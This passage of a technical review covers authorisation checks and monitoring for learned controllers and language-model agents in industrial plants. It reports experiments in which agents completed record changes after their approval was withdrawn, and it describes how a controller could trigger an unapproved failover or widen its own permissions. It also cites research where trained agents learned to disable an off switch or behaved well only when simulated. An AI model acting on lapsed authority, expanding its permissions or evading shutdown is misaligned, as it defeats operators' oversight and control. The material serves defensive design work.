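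Santos-Grueiro also reviewed 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12, the approval never covered what the agent did, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In the other five, an approval remained in force after a change, such as someone rewriting a script that a user had already approved. Thirteen of the 17 flaws came from one product, so the proportions may not be typical.

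In the main agent experiment, five models carried out 18 tasks that ended in a change to a service's records. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, the approval was withdrawn or one of the conditions changed. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority when the service did not check for it.

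| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some requests. A notice worked well for the stronger models, but only if it arrived before the agent sent its command. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, Qwen had already sent the command when the notice arrived. The status tool helped mainly GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while the other models did so in half of their runs or fewer. An owner therefore cannot rely on an agent to notice that its approval has lapsed.

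An agent can continue its task after a command is refused. In a second experiment, GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed software bugs, then tried to publish the results after they had lost approval to do so. The service accepted all 12 attempts when it didn't check the approval and none when it did. In 11 of the 12 runs with the check, the agent then followed its instructions and published to a test site for which it had separate approval.

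If the approval and the equipment belong to different systems, the approval system can issue a single-use permit that expires after a set time. The permit stays valid until then, even if the supervisor withdraws the approval. A ten-second permit could therefore allow the pump to start almost ten seconds after the withdrawal. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the whole exchange typically took about 50 milliseconds, which is acceptable for a pump but far too slow for some electrical protection messages.

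### Movements that outlast their approval

Starting a pump takes one scan, but some commands take much longer to carry out. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated 30-tonne excavator directed by a language model. The operator approves where the excavator may dump soil, and software generates the motion. The approval becomes a one-use lease tied to that exact motion, so the gateway refuses any other motion, even one that would have been acceptable on its own.

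Just before the excavator moves, the gateway checks the lease, the operator's current permissions and the position of the joints. In a test of its software, it blocked all 552 attacks and accepted all 120 legitimate requests. A version that checked at this point only whether the lease was genuine, unexpired and unused let through 120 unauthorised motions. Another version, which required the machine to be in exactly the same position as at approval, rejected 24 of the 120 legitimate requests. Approvals for physical equipment therefore need to tolerate small changes in the equipment's state. An approval to run the tank's pump at 60% with the level at 3.00 metres should still hold at 3.01 metres, but not cover running the pump at 90%.

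The gateway also rechecks the operator's permission every 10 milliseconds during the movement. When the operator closed the dumping site partway through, an excavator without this check still dumped up to 1.23 cubic metres there. With the check, it dumped nothing if the site closed before dumping began, and at most 0.33 cubic metres if the site closed after dumping had begun.

### When refusing a command disturbs the process

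The excavator also shows that stopping an action can cause new problems. Freezing the machine, the simplest response to a lost approval, spilled slightly less soil than a planned stop (0.24 against 0.33 cubic metres). But if the loaded arm was swinging, freezing overloaded the swing motor and threw the arm back by 25 degrees. The planned stop used at most 74% of the motor's normal torque, and the arm swung back by only 0.05 degrees. Heydari Shahna and colleagues paused the simulation while the software worked out each stop, typically for 0.14 seconds, but a real excavator would keep moving.

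Shraga and colleagues likewise warn that holding the previous action is not always safe. If a tank is about to overflow, an order to close the inlet valve is worth carrying out even if it arrives late. D'Agati and colleagues therefore exempt stop commands from every check that could block them. A stop also cancels earlier commands to the same equipment. Without that rule, XAIR released 238 of 330 restart commands after the stop. With the rule, it released none.

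The owner has to look at the process to decide which commands count as stops. Stopping the outlet pump while the inlet valve is open fills the tank, so on this plant it may be the more dangerous command. The validity period also has to be longer than the network delay. When D'Agati and colleagues made it shorter, the system refused valid commands.

For most other commands, a refusal is a good reason to ask the controller for a new decision based on current readings. If the gate rejected one of the tank controller's setpoints and did nothing else, the old setpoint would stay in force for another five minutes.

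Refusals should be rare for commands that take effect quickly. In a job shop's production log, D'Agati and colleagues found that the machine's state had changed within a minute for fewer than 1% of decisions, unless the decision came at the moment the machine fell idle. After an hour, the share was between 5% and 43%, depending on how the plant scheduled its work. The checks are therefore most useful for commands that wait for a person or a slow model, where a short delay to make a new decision usually does little harm.

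### Finding stale commands in the log

If the log records only that the gate approved a restart and that the pump started, nobody can tell whether the approval was still valid when the pump started. Each entry also needs the time of the decision, the version number the command relied on, the approval's identifier, any withdrawal of the approval, and the result of each check. D'Agati and colleagues record authorisation, release and effect separately, and mark the effect as unknown until the equipment confirms it. Otherwise, an investigator could mistake a command that the gate withheld for one that the PLC carried out.

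The most useful addition to the log is the PLC's own version number in the scan that started the pump. If the command relied on version 41 and the pump started at version 42, the command was stale. Timestamps are less reliable. In D'Agati and colleagues' tests, one computer's clock was off by up to about 55 milliseconds, while the pump starts only 30 milliseconds after the last check. With an error that large, the log could list the pause and the restart in the wrong order.

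Refused commands should be logged too. Svenska kraftnät's substations send no confirmation when they ignore a late command, so the control centre can't tell an ignored command from a lost one. The guideline recommends that each substation count the late commands it receives. XAIR's log of committed commands leaves out stops because they skip the commit step, so the owner would have to record stops separately.

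## How a controller's outputs can change who may give commands

The checks described so far compare a command with a record of who may give it, and they mostly assume that only people change that record. This record is the plant's protection state, which specifies who may command what at a given moment. On the tank plant, it consists of the allowlist rows whose conditions currently hold. A learned controller's outputs may alter it:

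P(t+1) = g(P(t), u(t))

P(t) is the protection state at step t, and u(t) is the controller's output. The function g stands for everything that turns one protection state into the next, including the filter's rules, the PLC's program and the physics of the tank. People change P too, but the equation leaves them out to isolate the controller's effect.

A monitor can check commands only against P, which may differ from A, the set of commands the owner has authorised. If the controller's output adds to P a command that is not in A, the monitor will accept that unauthorised command even though it is working as designed.

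### Four ways to change the protection state

| Route | Example on the tank plant |
|---|---|
| Editing lists or accounts | A language-model agent with access to the filter's settings adds a row for a supplier's laptop |
| Switching modes | The learned controller triggers an alarm that puts the plant in manual mode, so the operator station may now command the valve and pump |
| Delegating to other agents or services | An agent starts a second agent and passes on its own permissions |
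| Earning trust | The filter admits any source whose commands resemble recent ones, and most of the recent ones came from the learned controller |

Edits to the list are the easiest to detect, because anyone can compare the list with an earlier copy. That comparison may not reveal the other routes, because they can leave every row unchanged.

The mode can change without any message about authority. In the Darmstadt heating network, the learned controller's choices affect the temperature that triggers the fallback controller, so a series of permitted commands can change which controller is in charge. That switch is a safety measure and gives control to the more trusted controller, but another plant's rules might give it to a less trusted one.

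Delegation is mainly an issue for language-model agents. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) treat an agent's new helper as a separate party that the user has never assessed. They argue that an agent's permission to create a helper does not give the helper all of the agent's permissions.

A learned allowlist can make a plant trust a source because of messages that the source itself has sent. Barbosa and colleagues added each new connection to the list after one alarm, but only to count alarms. A filter that did this in service would admit any source after its first message. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to actions instead of sources. Its shield continually updates the list of actions that a learner may take in each state, using data from the learner's own exploration.

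### A failover that nobody approved

Row 5 of the tank's allowlist lets the standby server change the setpoint when the primary server is down. Suppose the filter checks whether the primary is down by reading a "primary degraded" flag in the PLC's memory. The learned controller exchanges data with the primary server all day, so it would be among the first machines to lose contact if the server failed. The owner therefore lets the controller set the flag.

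| Time | Event | Filter's response to setpoint commands from the standby server |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Both servers are working and the mark is off | Refuse |
| 02:05 | The controller sets the mark, although the primary server is still working | Accept |
| 02:06 | The standby server writes a setpoint of 3.9 metres | Accept |
| 02:10 | The controller clears the mark | Refuse |

No list entry changed and every message matched a row, so the filter raised no alarm. A consequence check and a residual test would pass the command too, because 3.9 metres is within the permitted range and the level rises as predicted.

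The controller may have mistaken a slow reply for a failure. But if an intruder had taken over the standby server, that mistake would have given the intruder control of the setpoint for five minutes. The owner meant the standby server to take over when the primary fails, not whenever the mark is on, so the command at 02:06 was in P but not in A.

Detection rules could make such a failover harder to notice. MITRE ATT&CK's rules suppress alerts for activity that fully matches an approved procedure, and a controller that can start a failover may be able to produce that match. This is an inference, because the rules do not mention learned controllers. Whether alerts are suppressed also depends on how the owner writes the procedure. If an approved failover must begin with an operator's acknowledgement, one that begins with the mark alone does not fully match, and the rules should not suppress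 the alert.

### The argument and its premises

The general argument is short:

1. Who may command the equipment depends on the state of the plant.
2. The controller's outputs affect the state of the plant.
3. Therefore, the controller's outputs affect who may command the equipment.

A rule lets the standby server act when the primary is down, so a filter must determine whether the primary is down before applying it, and the answer depends on the plant. A plant manager could still reject the first premise on the grounds that authority comes from the owner, not from the plant, since the rule itself was the same before and after the controller set the mark. This objection succeeds for a plant where no permission has a condition, but such a plant could not have automatic failover or separate permissions for manual mode.

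The second premise is true of every working controller, but the outputs may not change the part of the state that permissions depend on. The controller's job is to change the water level, whereas most permissions depend on marks and modes. If the outputs don't affect any of the conditions that permissions depend on, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The argument is valid only if the second premise is that the outputs affect those conditions.

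Engineers have to check this for each plant, and preventing the controller from writing to marks is not enough. Suppose the owner adopts the emergency rule suggested earlier, which lets any of the five machines close the inlet valve once the level passes 4 metres. The PLC fills the tank to 0.1 metres above the setpoint before it closes the valve. A permitted setpoint of 4 metres would raise the level to 4.1 metres and give all five machines authority to close the valve.

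A cleaner who unplugs the primary server also changes who may give commands, because the standby server can then legitimately give them. Nobody redesigns a plant's permissions because of that, since the cleaner might do it once and someone would ask why. The controller poses a greater risk, though the difference is one of degree, because it acts 288 times a day and its training searches for whatever outputs increase its reward.

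### Whether a right can leak

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies a similar question about shared computers. It represents a protection state as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program that can act), a column for each object (such as a file), and rights in the cells. Subjects can also be objects. A fixed set of procedures can change the table. Each procedure checks for certain rights and, if they are present, takes simple steps such as adding a right, deleting one, or creating a new subject.

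A procedure leaks a right if it puts that right in a cell that did not contain it before. A starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of procedures can leak it.

The failover example fits this model. Suppose the primary server holds a right called "degraded" over itself whenever the mark is on. One procedure lets the controller add this right. Another tests for it and, if it is present, gives the standby server the right to write the setpoint. That right has then leaked to the standby server, although neither procedure is faulty by itself.

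Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine safety for every system of this kind. They built a table that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape. Each subject represents one square of the tape, and its rights over itself record the symbol on that square. Procedures carry out the machine's moves and create a new subject when the machine needs more tape. A chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether that will happen.

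The proof relies on a system that can keep creating subjects. If no procedure can create anything, an algorithm can always determine whether the system is safe, although it may be very slow for a large table. The theorem is therefore more relevant to language-model agents that can start other agents than to the tank's five machines.

An algorithm also exists for systems in which each procedure takes only one step. Tripunitara and Li found a faulty assumption in the 1976 proof of how hard that case is, and corrected the proof in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

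Some leaks are intentional, because a useful system has to let someone grant rights. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before testing it. The tank's owner would remove the operators and engineers but keep the controller, then test what the controller could change without their help.

### Rights that pass between agents

*Foundational Results*, a chapter in a security textbook, credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with a system in which an algorithm can determine safety quickly. They published it in 1976, the same year as the impossibility proof. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, describes this take-grant model, which has four rules:

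- **Take:** a subject with the take right over another party can acquire any right that party holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with the grant right over another party can give that party any right it holds itself.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new subject or object and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can delete rights that it holds over another party.

A party's ability to obtain a right depends on whether suitable chains of take and grant rights connect the parties. Checking this takes time proportional to the size of the initial system, even though subjects can create new parties without limit.

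If two subjects cooperate, rights can pass between them in either direction. Suppose a scheduling agent has the take right over the learned controller, but the controller has no rights over the agent. The controller creates a shared folder and holds take and grant rights over it. The scheduling agent takes the grant right over the folder from the controller and uses that right to put its own rights in the folder. The controller then uses its take right to obtain them. An owner who lets one agent take permissions from another should therefore assume that permissions can also pass the other way.

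The take-grant model handles delegation well, but it doesn't include physical conditions, so it would miss permissions that depend on the water level. Bishop also models information separately from rights. If one agent can write to a file and another can read it, information can pass between them without any change in permissions. If a permission consists of a secret key, an agent could pass on the permission by writing the key in a shared log.

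### The confused deputy

A controller can also use another program's authority without obtaining any new rights. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case of this at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

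The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and could not specify which it was using for a particular write. The code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct, and according to Hardy, it became wrong only when someone gave the compiler permission to write in the directory.

A plant service can have the same flaw. Suppose the owner allows a reporting service, but not the learned controller, to set the degraded mark. The service also writes its results to any PLC address that the caller names. If the controller requests a report and gives the mark's address, the service will overwrite the mark. The filter will pass the service's message because it comes from an approved source and goes to an address which that source may change.

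Hardy's remedy is a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The caller would have to supply a token for the address, and the controller has none for the mark. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove that capabilities are fundamentally different from access control and give the first formal definition of a program that is free from confused deputy attacks.

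Capabilities may be hard to add to an existing plant. Hardy warns that some systems added capabilities to older mechanisms and got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. The tank's PLC cannot check tokens, so the service or a device in front of the PLC would have to check them.

### Which sources the tank's controller could make legitimate

The tank plant is small enough for us to work through every case. Suppose the controller may set the degraded mark, a high-level alarm at 4 metres puts the plant in manual mode, and a person must approve each work order.

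| Condition | Whether the controller can bring it about alone | Source that gains authority |
|---|---|---|
| Primary server marked degraded | Yes, by setting the mark | Standby server, over the setpoint |
| Manual mode | Yes, by choosing a setpoint of 4 metres, which triggers the alarm | Operator station, over the valve and pump |
| Open work order | No, because a person has to approve it | Engineering station, over the PLC's program |

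Three yes-or-no conditions have eight possible combinations. Starting in automatic mode, with the mark off and no open work order, the controller can reach four of them, including the starting one. It can therefore make setpoint commands from the standby server legitimate, as well as valve and pump commands from the operator station.

The controller can't give authority to the engineering station or to a laptop that uses its own address. But once the plant is in manual mode, a laptop that forges the operator station's address can open the inlet valve.

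A small change in a connected system can alter this result. If the maintenance software opened a work order whenever the controller reported a sensor fault, the controller could bring about all eight combinations. The engineering station could then load a new PLC program without anyone approving the work.

A computer can easily repeat the calculation for a larger plant, because even 20 conditions have only about a million combinations. Listing everything the controller can influence is harder. An engineer who forgot that the alarm changes the mode would wrongly conclude that only the standby server could gain authority. A gate that blocks commands predicted to raise the level above 4 metres would prevent the change to manual mode, but would not stop the controller from setting the mark.

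### Why the controller needs no intent

A controller can learn to change the protection state without any representation of who may give commands. Suppose the filter relaxes its limit on how fast the setpoint may change during a failover, so that the standby server can quickly restore the plant. Suppose also that it normally blocks 20% of the learned controller's commands, but only 5% during a failover. At 288 commands a day, those rates amount to about 58 and 14 blocked commands. If blocked commands reduce the reward, training can favour setting the failover mark because higher rewards tend to follow.

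*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies a broader version of this problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in the data it receives. Causing such a change may improve the algorithm's performance, but an algorithm trained only on immediate results will often not learn to do so. Krueger and colleagues call this a hidden incentive, and they tested whether a different training method could reveal it.

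In one test, an agent played a game against its own previous action. Defecting raised the agent's immediate reward by half a point but lowered its next reward by a full point. The agents were trained only on immediate reward, so they were supposed to defect, and with ordinary training they almost always did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, because the selection step favoured those whose earlier actions had improved their later rewards.

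The tank's owner could introduce a similar selection step without realising it. Suppose the owner trains 20 versions of the controller on immediate reward, runs each in a simulator for a month, and keeps the one with the fewest blocked commands. That choice would favour a version that sets the mark, even if none had learned to plan ahead.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the effect by moving agents between copies of the environment, so that each agent's actions benefited its successor instead of itself. This worked well in the simple tests but not in a simulated news-recommendation system. In that system, population-based training produced more accurate recommendations but also changed users' interests faster and further.

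*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses what happens when a supervisor blocks or replaces a learner's actions, and finds that the result depends on the learning algorithm. In one experiment, a supervisor could stop an agent from moving around a grid unless the agent first disabled its off switch.

| Algorithm | How it accounts for blocked or replaced actions | Learned to disable the off switch |
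|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores them | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Ignores them | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Accounts for those in later steps | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Accounts for all of them | Yes |

In another experiment, the supervisor simulated the agent's behaviour and stopped the real task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 runs, evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well in the simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task. A controller that behaves well in a simulator may therefore behave differently in the plant.

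The proof that Q-learning ignores blocks holds only under certain conditions. The training data must record the command that the PLC carried out, not the one the controller proposed. The reward must depend only on the plant's state and the command carried out, so the proof would not cover a reward that includes a separate penalty for blocked commands. The proof also covers only learners that store their estimates in a table, while many industrial controllers use neural networks. In Krueger and colleagues' game, Q-learning failed in three of five runs, even without a selection step.

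Ignoring interference also has a drawback. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone also learned to collect a small reward that made many of their later moves random. A plant controller trained this way might not learn to avoid commands that damage its own actuators.

All these experiments used small artificial environments, so they show that the mechanism can occur but not how often it would occur in a plant. Research on permissions is scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of language-model agents that keep information between tasks, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority.

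### Approval from another source

The most direct remedy is to treat any output that can change the protection state as a command and require approval from another source. The learned controller could still propose a failover, but could not start one by itself. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes a similar separation for business software, in which different layers propose, approve and carry out an action, and only the approving layer can widen what the system may do. The separation works only if the approving layer gets trustworthy information. Goujon presents the design as a concept and reports no test results.

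The second source can be an automated check. For example, the tank's filter could poll the primary server every five seconds and act on the degraded mark only after the server has missed three polls. This would delay a failover by about 15 seconds. If the inlet valve were open and the pump off, the level would rise by 2.5 centimetres in that time, which would do no harm. Some electrical protection systems could not wait that long.

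This remedy works less well when the controller changes the mode through the physical process, because there is no message to approve. The owner would have to require approval for the mode change itself, or prevent the controller from causing the physical condition that triggers it.

### A fixed reference list

Zhang and Zhang propose a fixed ceiling B, which contains every permission an agent could ever have under a given grant. Software can change the active permissions, but only within that ceiling:

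active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ B

An agent's permissions can shrink freely, but they can grow only if specified evidence supports the change, and only up to the limit set in the user's grant. Only the user can raise that limit, by issuing a new grant. The grant also lists the kinds of change under which it stays valid, such as a new tool or a new task phase. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent requests no new permissions.

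A fixed ceiling would prevent an agent from adding the supplier's laptop to the tank's allowlist, because the laptop is not in B. It would not prevent the false failover, because the owner has already given the standby server conditional permission to change the setpoint. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that if an agent can produce the evidence that activates a permission, the ceiling is the only guarantee against an attacker. The degraded mark is evidence of this kind, so the tank's owner needs an independent check on that mark as well as a ceiling.

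The guarantee also requires that every command go through a monitor the agent cannot alter, and that any permission an agent passes on stay within the ceiling. The tank plant meets the first requirement only if every route to the PLC goes through the filter. Zhang and Zhang have not yet measured how well the scheme works in practice.

### Signed and expiring delegation

Signatures can stop the controller from inventing the evidence for a failover. In Santos-Grueiro's design for checking authority at the moment of a change, trusted services sign the facts that an approval depends on, and a model's own output cannot count as evidence. On the tank plant, however, a failed primary server cannot sign a message to hand over control.

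The owner can get around this by having the primary server regularly confirm that it is working. It could send a signed statement every five seconds, each valid for 15 seconds, and the filter would admit the standby server only after the last statement had expired. The learned controller could not start a failover by setting a mark, although it might still do so if it could overload the primary server or the network.

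Delegation to the standby server should expire too. After a set period, such as ten minutes, someone has to renew it or the primary server has to resume control. Without an expiry, a temporary failover can become a permanent second source of commands. *Always-On Agents* warns that agents can keep permissions long after consent for them has lapsed, usually undetected.

### The case for lists that adapt

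Plants change, so a fixed list will eventually block legitimate work, such as the routine switch to a backup server in Barbosa and colleagues' recordings. For language-model agents, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, survey more than 200 papers and conclude that fixed permissions don't suit agents whose trustworthiness varies as they run. They recommend permissions that adapt to risk. Zhang and Zhang add that narrow permissions can lead to constant requests for approval, which people stop reading carefully.

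An adaptive list is also useful because it can withdraw permissions quickly. If the learned controller starts sending strange setpoints, the filter can narrow the controller's permitted range without waiting for a person.

Letting permissions shrink freely is less suitable for a plant than for office software. If an operator sends several unusual commands during an emergency, the filter might withdraw the operator station's permissions. The operator then could not close the inlet valve, and the tank may overflow. The owner should exempt a few protective commands from automatic withdrawal, just as D'Agati and colleagues exempted stop commands from checks that could block them.

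For the tank plant, a reasonable compromise is to let the filter adapt automatically within a fixed ceiling, using evidence that the learned controller does not produce. Failover stays fast because the standby server is already within the ceiling. A person has to approve any new machine, which is slower, but owners rarely need to add one within seconds.

People can also make mistakes when they revise the ceiling. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents software that checks whether a revision to an agent's permissions preserves its existing work. Even a revision that widens a permission can fail this check if the permission can be used only a limited number of times. Suppose an agent may start the tank's pump once an hour, and the owner also lets it use that permission for test runs. A test run could then use up the start that the agent needs to supply the town.

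In a trial of 51 revisions, the software approved all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that did not. But when Shivakumar and colleagues raised the number of reports an agent could send, the change passed the check and allowed the agent to send a second report. An owner therefore needs to check separately what a revision newly allows. Raising the pump's limit from one start an hour to two would preserve all the agent's existing work but also authorise a second start that the owner may not want.

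## False alarms and the response to an alarm

Every check described so far will sometimes raise an alarm about a legitimate command. Because unauthorised commands are rare, even an accurate monitor can produce hundreds of false alarms for each real one. The owner has to allow for this when deciding which actions an alarm may trigger in the plant.

### How few alarms are real

Suppose the owner runs five tanks like the example, each with an inlet valve and an outlet pump, and each of these ten actuators receives a command every five minutes. That makes 2,880 commands a day, or 1,051,200 a year, of which one is unauthorised. The monitor detects 99% of unauthorised commands and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of legitimate ones, which amounts to about 1,051 false alarms a year. The share of alarms that are real is

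0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1,051) ≈ 1 in 1,060

Even perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real only slightly, to 1 in 1,052. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million commands. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, the owner would need to see about 3 million legitimate commands in a row without a false alarm. That would take almost three years, during which they would probably retrain the learned controller many times.

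*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on how exceptions build up in detection rules, credits the security researcher Axelsson with this base-rate argument. It also cites measurements from a security operations centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to real attacks. Another 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason, so a more accurate detector would not remove them.

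Three false alarms a day would add little to an operator's workload. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' guidance *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (IChemE Safety Centre, 2021) gives a target of about one alarm per operator console every ten minutes, or 144 a day. The greater danger is that operators stop believing the alarms, because they would see about a thousand false ones for each real one. The same guidance warns that operators who receive too many irrelevant alarms get into the habit of ignoring them.

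The owner can reduce the number of false alarms by having the monitor decide less often. In Blakely's tests, one neural detector produced about a twentieth as many scores as a detector that scored each sample. If the tanks' monitor judged commands in batches of 20 with the same error rates, it would raise about 53 false alarms a year, and about one alarm in 54 would be real. But a batch takes ten minutes to arrive, and the level in a filling tank rises by a metre in that time.

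### Requiring two signals

The owner could instead require two monitors to agree. If the second has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, the probability that both wrongly flag a given command is 0.001 × 0.001, which amounts to about one false alarm a year. Both will flag 0.99 × 0.99, or 98%, of unauthorised commands, so almost half of the resulting alarms are real.

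The calculation depends heavily on the two monitors' false alarms being independent. This table shows what happens if the second monitor is more likely to raise a false alarm when the first has done so, with joint detection still at 98%.

| Share of the first monitor's false alarms that the second repeats | Joint false alarms a year | Share of joint alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 | 1 in 2 |
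| 1% | 11 | 1 in 12 |
| 10% | 105 | 1 in 108 |
| 50% | 526 | 1 in 537 |

Different monitors often raise false alarms for the same reason. A drifting level sensor can set off both a residual test and a comparison with past levels. Even a source check and a behaviour check may both raise alarms when staff test the standby server, because the server and the setpoints it sends are unusual.

A person who checks an alarm may not be independent of the monitor that raised it. A presentation by the Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), part of Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, lists conditions that break the assumption of independence, including an operator's reliance on the control system's own sensor and alarm display. If the level sensor reads a metre too low, an operator who checks the alarm on the screen will see the same wrong level that the monitor used.

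Requiring monitors to agree can also miss attacks that only one of them can detect. When Blakely simulated sensors frozen at a fixed value on the sodium loop, a detector based on levels separated the frozen readings from normal ones perfectly. A detector based on changes scored them as less suspicious than normal readings, because a frozen sensor lacks the usual noise. A rule that required both detectors to agree would probably have missed the attack.

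When a plant has two monitors that measure different things, the owner should investigate an alarm from either one, so that fewer attacks are missed. They should wait for alarms from both before taking a drastic step, to avoid disrupting the plant needlessly.

### Six responses and how each can fail

An owner can respond to an alarm in at least six ways, and each can make matters worse on the tank plant.

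| Response | What happens | A case where it makes matters worse |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The operator sees an alarm and the command goes ahead | The alarm is false, but the operator believes it and closes the inlet valve just before the morning peak. The town uses 3 cubic metres a minute, so a tank at 3 metres is empty in 20 minutes. |
| Delay for approval | The command waits for a person | At 4.2 metres and rising, an order to close the inlet valve waits five minutes for a supervisor. The tank overflows after three. |
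| Block | The gate refuses the command and the old setpoint stays | The controller tries to raise the level from 2.1 to 3.8 metres before an unusually hot afternoon. With the command blocked, peak demand empties the tank in 42 minutes instead of 76. |
| Hold the last value | The valve and pump stay as they are, whatever the level | The valve is open and the pump is off at 3 metres. The tank overflows in 15 minutes. |
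| Switch to the fallback controller | A simpler controller takes over | The level sensor reads 2 metres too low. The fallback controller uses the same sensor and overfills the tank while trying to reach 3 metres. |
| Shut down | The inlet valve closes and the pump stops | The alarm is false, and the town loses its water while firefighters need it. |

The choice depends on the probability p that the alarm is real, the harm H that the response would prevent, and the cost C of responding needlessly. A response is worthwhile on average if

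p × H > (1 − p) × C

H has to be more than about 1,060 times C with one monitor, but only slightly larger than C with two independent monitors. Delaying a setpoint change by a few minutes usually does almost no harm, so a single alarm may justify it. Shutting down on every alarm would cut off the town's water about three times a day.

The best response to an alarm may also come too late. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, searched for attacks that an industrial control system detects only after its recovery procedure can no longer work. They tested 517 simulated scenarios based on manufacturing, chemical and water-treatment testbeds. In 222, the procedure could not restore the plant in time, and in 170 it caused a new hazard. At detection, the water plant typically had 7 seconds of margin left. The search targeted such cases, so the counts do not show how common they are.

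Adding an existing attack detector prevented 20% or 28% of the 392 failures, depending on the detector, while strengthening the plants' own configurations prevented 72%. Abbas and colleagues recommend setting alarm thresholds according to how long recovery takes, but note that earlier alarms can mean more false ones.

### When a person can act in time

One of HSE's principles in *Why is alarm management an issue?* is that each alarm should be set early enough for the operator to carry out a defined response before the situation gets worse. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, an operator needs ten minutes on average to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process recover. The level in a filling tank rises by a metre in that time, so the alarm would have to sound at 3.5 metres to prevent an overflow at 4.5 metres. But the owner permits levels up to 4 metres, so many ordinary fills would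 set it off.

Nuclear plants allow more time. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator, calls for automatic protection against faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. If the tank's owner allowed 30 minutes, the alarm would have to sound at 1.5 metres, which is below the lowest permitted level. ONR developed the rule for complex plants and accepts that simpler ones may justify a shorter time. Even so, the inlet valve needs an automatic rule that closes it before the tank overflows.

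People can deal better with slower problems. At peak demand, a tank at 3 metres takes an hour to empty with the inlet valve open, which may be long enough to arrange another supply. Starting a pump too often can take weeks to damage it. By contrast, opening a circuit breaker can cut off customers at once, so a person can only approve the command beforehand or restore power afterwards.

ONR compares the time available to respond to an alarm with the time the operator needs. Engineers calculate the time available from a model of the fault, and estimate the time needed by analysing or observing the operator's task. The operator can need more time during an attack, when many alarms sound together. The IChemE Safety Centre gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood that an operator cannot manage. At the Milford Haven refinery in 1994, staff faced a barrage of alarms for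 five hours before an explosion.

Even an operator with enough time will sometimes make a mistake. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* puts alarms that rely on a human response in a low-integrity class if they reduce the risk of a major accident by a factor of ten or less. If a plant owner claims a larger reduction, the alarm and response must meet the standard for safety instrumented systems.

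ONR also advises letting operators start a safety action but not cancel a correct one. On the tank plant, an operator could close the inlet valve early but could not reopen it while the level was too high. This protects against an operator who misreads an alarm and an intruder at the operator's station. The automatic rule should also have its own level sensor.

### The joint guidance on AI

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published guidance on AI in operational technology with other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Much of its advice concerns what an owner needs to have ready before an alarm:

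- **Logs:** Record the inputs and outputs of AI components, and give the AI an identity in the log that no person or other machine shares.
- **Safe limits:** Define a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff can tell when to restore the system.
- **Human intervention:** Limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. Where AI changes control logic, use thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to trigger human review.
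- **Conventional control:** Keep a way to return to ordinary automation or manual operation, and decide in advance when poor AI performance should trigger it.
- **False alarms:** Find out how often the system gives false positives and false negatives, and compare the false positives with the base rate of true ones.

The agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also warn that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. This makes switching to manual operation less reliable as a response to an alarm, because an operator who hasn't run the tank by hand for two years may need more time than is available. The owner could arrange regular practice, although the guidance doesn't set a schedule.

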